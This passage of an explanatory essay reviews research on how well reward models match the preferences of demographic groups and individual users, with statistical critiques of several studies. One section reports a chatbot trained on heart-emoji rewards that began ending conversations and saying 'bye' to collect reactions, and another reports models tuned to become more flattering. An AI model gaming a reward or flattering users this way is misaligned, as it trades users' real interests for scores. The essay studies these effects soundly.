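Elle then tried to steer the scores by adding demographic information to the prompt in three ways: a short description, such as "I was born as a female", an instruction to answer as a member of the target group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. None reliably improved alignment with the group, and most models did better without the extra text. The effect sizes were 0.148 for the instruction, 0.086 for the description and 0.064 for the survey question, all small by the usual standards.

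The failure is less surprising given that adding raw information about a user often lowered reward models' accuracy in other tests. A demographic label is also weak evidence of what one person thinks. But Elle's test was less demanding than predicting an individual's opinion, since the target was the whole group's spread of answers.

### How indifference can look like alignment

Elle's measure depends on the scale of the scores, which training only loosely determines. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores highest, but a small multiplier makes the softmax percentages nearly equal, and a large one gives the top response almost 100%.

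The table applies this to the scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the example, with three invented groups.

| Group's answers, from "very good" to "very bad" | Scores × 0.1 | Original scores | Scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive (70%, 20%, 5%, 5%) | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Divided (30%, 25%, 20%, 25%) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Mostly negative (5%, 5%, 20%, 70%) | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The reward model scores "very good" highest in every column. But with the smallest scores, it looks almost perfectly aligned with the divided group, and only slightly closer to the group that prefers "very good" than to the group with the opposite view. So the ranking of groups changes across the columns while the ranking of responses stays the same. Elle argues that the ranking of groups matters more than the alignment values because preference training depends on relative scores, but those are the scores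 of responses, not of groups.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, which is a reason to keep the original scale. But the size of the differences also depends on the training method, how long training lasts, and whether the labels were pooled. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found very large differences in scale among ten reward models, a different set from the seven that Elle tested. On the same prompt, the variance of the scores was 12.0 for one Skywork model and below 0.001 for ArmoRM, from another developer. For two responses whose scores are two standard deviations apart, softmax would give the higher-scoring one a probability of about 99.9% with the Skywork model and less than 52% with ArmoRM.

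The PRISM results may show the same problem. Each choice in PRISM comes from one person. To reach an alignment of 0.93 with single choices, a reward model would have to give about 99% to the chosen answer nearly every time, which no reward model comes close to. The human distributions must therefore come from something other than single choices, but the paper describes only briefly how they were calculated. If Elle turned ratings into proportional shares, PRISM's average ratings for chosen and rejected responses, 82 and 54, would become 60% and 40%. A model that gave each answer 50% would then have an alignment of 0.91, higher than six of the seven reward models.

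Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this kind of artefact in language models. They gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. Because the models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A", they averaged the answers over different orders of the options. The averaged answers were closer to an even split between the options than to the answers of the US population or any state. As a result, the models looked most aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

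The pattern also held on the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. Among income groups, people with low incomes had the most evenly spread answers, and among political groups, moderates did. This fits Elle's finding that people with low incomes ranked well and those with more extreme views ranked badly. It could explain why seven reward models ranked the groups in a similar order, since the order would come from the groups' answers and not from anything the models had learned.

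Sharp scores only partly avoid the problem. A model that put all its weight on one of four options, chosen at random, would have an average alignment of 0.67 with a group that always chose one of the middle options, and 0.50 with a group that always chose one of the ends. Elle doesn't report how a model with equal or random scores would rank the groups. Without that comparison, the ranking is weak evidence that reward models favour the opinions of poorer or less educated people.

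### Survey answers and chatbot responses

Even with a better measure, the reward models would be scoring text unlike the full replies to people's requests that they mostly learned from. A survey option such as "A very good thing" is a few words long and states an opinion. Someone who holds that opinion might still want a chatbot to give the arguments on each side or decline to answer, and Elle left out the survey's refusal option. The study therefore compares what reward models score highly with what people believe, which may differ from what they want a chatbot to tell them.

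Elle checked whether the prompt's format affected the ranking of the options and found no significant change, but the check used only one survey question.

The reward models are also old. Elle collected the scores between March and November 2024, and one of the seven models is a smaller relative of the OpenAssistant model that Padmakumar and colleagues tested. Elle planned to repeat the work on newer models. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the steering results apply to current generative reward models, which follow instructions much better.

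### Group differences in human ratings

People's own choices between chatbots differ by group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once and pick the better one. They used these choices to estimate how each group would rank 28 language models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

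A reward model that gives everyone the same scores can't match the rankings of both age groups. But a small difference in preference can move a model many places, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may reflect what people of different ages ask about. Petrova and colleagues didn't test reward models, so their results show how far groups differ but not which group a reward model would match.

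Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this more directly with 23 open language models acting as judges. The judges rated emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The researchers used the same Wasserstein measure as Elle to compare the probabilities each judge gave to the five ratings with the ratings that people in each demographic group had given the same text. Because that measure can favour evenly spread answers, they also checked how often the judge's most likely rating matched the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on how concentrated the probabilities are.

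When given no demographic information, the judges agreed most with White and college-educated raters. For instruction-tuned judges, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, which is like getting an extra 19% of the ratings wrong by one step. The gap was nearly twice as large for judges without this tuning. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01.

The result for education conflicts with Elle's, in which less educated people ranked near the top. The two studies used different kinds of models and questions, so both could be right. Occhipinti and colleagues took more care to rule out the effect of evenly spread answers, but each text in their data had only about six ratings in all, and many groups had just a few people per text.

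Telling the instruction-tuned judges which group to represent had little effect on average, but it moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. In one example, four women had rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws. Two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one chose the most offensive. Telling Llama 70B to answer as a woman changed its answer a great deal, but the new answer showed little of the women's disagreement, with 84% on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the two most offensive ratings.

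### Reward models that value different things

The choice of reward model can change which answers score highest, which suggests that the scores don't simply reflect human preferences. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabularies had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. One developer's reward model built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while the same developer's model built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

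The researchers also compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had recorded 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. The reward models agreed more with one another than with these visitors, who are not a representative sample. Kendall's τ averaged 0.55 between two reward models (agreement on about 78% of pairs) and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's ranking (about 64%).

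Some differences look like side effects of training for harmlessness. "Black people" ranked around 200th on the website but around 6,600th on average among the reward models. The researchers suspect that names of identity groups appear often in the rejected responses used for training, so the models learn to give the names themselves low scores. A ranking of short answers can't show how a model would score a full reply that mentions the same group, but it suggests that a reward model could disadvantage some users even if its scores didn't favor any answer to a survey question.

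*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the underlying language models. In 27 positively worded versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships. In 27 negative versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The researchers then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training but never closed. In separate runs, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that amount didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

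## Whether agreement with users carries over to the trained model

People tend to like language models trained on user feedback, but training with a reward model that agrees with users more often doesn't reliably lead to responses they like better. Two recent studies compared reward models of different accuracy and found at best a weak link between accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses. Both studies are too small to rule out a stronger link, and users didn't judge the responses in either one.

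### Why accuracy can mislead

Pairwise accuracy counts every comparison equally, but best-of-N returns only the response with the highest score. Ranking two poor responses in the wrong order makes no difference as long as neither scores highest. Suppose a user would rank four responses A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and three hypothetical reward models rank them as follows.

| Reward model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | Response returned |
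|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | Second best |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | Best |
| D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 | Worst |

The most accurate ranking doesn't return the best response, and two equally accurate rankings return the best and the worst.

A reward model's rare errors can also matter far more when it selects responses than when it is tested on pairs. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses have a flaw that users dislike, and the reward model always scores those responses highest but ranks all other pairs correctly. Only 9.5% of randomly drawn pairs contain one flawed response and one sound one, so the reward model is about 90% accurate, far better than reward models usually do on real votes. But a set of 16 responses has a 56% chance of including at least one flawed response (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so best-of-16 would return a flawed response to more than half of all prompts, compared with 5%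 if responses were chosen at random. Reinforcement learning could be worse still, because it makes high-scoring responses more common.

### Steering a response word by word

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models for personalised assistants. They argue that training a separate language model for each user costs too much and that best-of-N is too slow, which leaves reward-guided decoding. A language model writes one token at a time. In reward-guided decoding, it proposes several likely next tokens, the reward model scores the text so far with each of them added, and the system picks the token with the highest total:

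total = language model's score for the token + w × reward for the text so far

The weight w sets how much influence the reward model has. Ordinary accuracy tests compare finished responses, so they don't measure how well the reward model scores half-written sentences, as it has to do here.

The researchers therefore also measured policy accuracy, the percentage of preference pairs in which the combined score is higher for the preferred response. (The "policy" is the language model being steered.) Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, but the language model's own score is 1.5 points higher for the rejected one. With w set to 1, the combined score is higher for the rejected response, even though the reward model ranked the two correctly.

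On a dataset of summaries, a personalised method called MPU ranked 77% of pairs correctly alone but only 50% to 55% when combined with the language model. The language model alone ranked 62% to 65% correctly, so adding the reward model lowered accuracy. Another method, LoRE, kept nearly all of its accuracy, with 83% alone and 81% in combination. On PRISM, a general reward model that did not distinguish between users ranked 78% of pairs correctly and a personalised one called VPL ranked 68%, but both fell to about 65% in combination.

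Across the two datasets, Kendall's τ between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. With only eight methods on each dataset, τ must reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results are compatible with either no link or a moderate one.

Policy accuracy still tests a system on responses it did not write. To test what the system writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which each prompt is the abstract of a research paper. The preferred response is the title the paper's author gave it, and the rejected response is the title of a similar paper by someone else. The system writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 scores the word overlap between that title and the author's from 0 to 100. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

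| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| MPU-Avg (personalised) | 67.3% | 45.92 |
| LoRE (personalised) | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| No reward model | – | 45.46 |
| No reward model, retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.90 |

Reward models almost 20 points apart in accuracy led to equally good titles, but none of these titles were much better than those the language model wrote without guidance. Their ROUGE-1 scores also stayed within 0.05 points of one another at all four sizes of language model, so the guidance probably changed the titles in much the same way whichever reward model supplied it. These results don't show what an accurate reward model could do with more influence. One variant of the general reward model, also 85% accurate, had the highest policy accuracy of the guided methods (78%) but scored only 38.9 on ROUGE-1, well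 below the unguided model. Rezk and colleagues suggest that a single badly scored token can make the rest of a response go wrong, even when the scores are right on average.

Another explanation is the way the pairs were built. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it by checking which title fits the abstract. A language model that writes a title from the abstract will usually stay on topic anyway, so the reward model's extra accuracy may reflect a skill the language model already has. Consistent with this, general reward models were among the most accurate, even though they have no information about the author's style.

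ROUGE-1 is also a narrow measure of success, because an author might be just as happy with a title in different words. But the reward models' own scores would have been a worse guide. The general reward model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but the guided titles were only half a point higher on ROUGE-1. Another method, GenARM, did so 99.8% of the time, although its titles matched the authors' titles slightly less closely than the unguided ones did.

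### A correlation based on six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench*, which built its answer pairs from users' stated needs, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It used six reward models that return only a score to improve the answers of a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers in one test and supplied the scores for reinforcement learning in the other. A larger language model then graded the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they met the user's needs. Without a reward model, the small model averaged 0.136.

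| Reward model | Average accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Accuracy on the paper's benchmark has a Spearman correlation with the grades of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two earlier tests of personalisation, built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 with the same grades. The paper concludes that accuracy on its benchmark "strongly correlates" with the quality of the resulting answers.

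Six reward models are too few to support that. For six items without ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 35

and there are 720 ways to order them. Just 12 of these orders give a correlation of 0.886 or more with a fixed ranking, and 12 give −0.886 or less, which makes 24 out of 720, or 3.3%. The next possible value, 0.829, would occur by chance 5.8% of the time in one direction or the other. A correlation therefore has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. About a quarter of random orders would do at least as well as 0.37, and about a third would do at least as well as 0.26.

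The paper argues that its rankings are robust because it measured each model's accuracy in each subject area on roughly 1,000 pairs, to within about 3 points. That margin describes only how precisely the benchmark measures these six reward models. The strength of the evidence that accuracy and answer quality would go together in other reward models depends on how many models were tested, not how many pairs. The order of the six is also uncertain, since four of them have average accuracies within 3 points of one another.

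The correlations also depend heavily on one model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was barely better than guessing on the benchmark but came second in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. There is no good reason to exclude it, and even 0.90 would not be significant with the five remaining models. But because removing one model changes the correlations this much, the results can't show whether the link is weak or strong.

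The paper's most impressive figures are its NDCG scores, 0.92 out of 1 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for reinforcement learning. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking, and InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both tests. Under the paper's formula, putting the right model first guarantees a score of at least 0.90, however badly the other five are ordered. A random ranking would put the right model first one time in six.

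The new benchmark also had an advantage over the two earlier ones, because the grader used the same questions and lists of needs. The reinforcement learning test was unusually harsh, with no penalty for drifting away from the original language model. With Skywork-V2-8B, the grade rose to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell to 0.02 on questions about society. Such swings are better evidence of which reward models still work in training without that penalty than of how well they agree with users.

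### When real users judge the results

The largest experiment with real users comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart emoji on a response, which happens to about one message in 1,000. The reward model then scored ten versions of the chatbot's language model, none trained directly on this score. Across the versions, the average score had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried them.

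The researchers then trained two versions partly on the score and compared them with a third trained without it, using at least a million live prompts for each version.

| Weight on the heart score in training | Reward model's average score | Heart reactions | Separate helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +18% | +10% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
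| High | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Here the reward model's predictions did carry over to users' behaviour. But people often put hearts on goodbye messages, and the version with the most weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying "bye" turn after turn. This kind of error is rare enough to have little effect on a test score, but it becomes more common in training. A heart also doesn't show which of two responses a user prefers. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and recommend using it only alongside other checks. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices, so it isn't clear whether users would have noticed the decline.

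*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a similar live test on the Chinese platform RedNote. Users engaged more with AI search answers from a model trained on several reward scores than with those from the existing model. The paper interprets this as a sign that users found the answers helpful, though reading time is an indirect measure of helpfulness.

Smaller studies have measured directly whether people prefer personalised answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), researchers estimated the preferences of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose the personalised answer over GPT-4o's original 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. This shows that a reward model fitted to very few choices can lead to answers people like better, but some of the changes might have pleased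 anyone. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants chose an assistant's personalised responses 62% of the time, even though the assistant had adapted them to invented people rather than to the participants. A test of personalisation therefore needs to check whether users prefer answers tailored to them over answers tailored to someone else.

When PRISM participants returned for a study by Kirk and colleagues, the models tuned on their 2023 ratings also did better on emotional wellbeing, which the original study hadn't covered. The tuning made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, according to an LLM judge that scored both traits from 1 to 10. Participants rated flattering responses higher, by 2.3 points out of 100 for each extra point of flattery, after adjusting for length and other traits. A model can therefore match what people choose in a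 short session by taking on traits they might not want over months of use. The experiment didn't measure preferences over that longer period.

None of these experiments with real users compared a more accurate reward model with a less accurate one. A direct test would train copies of the same language model with reward models of known accuracy and have users compare the results without knowing which was which. It would also need many more than six reward models, since an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would require about 30.
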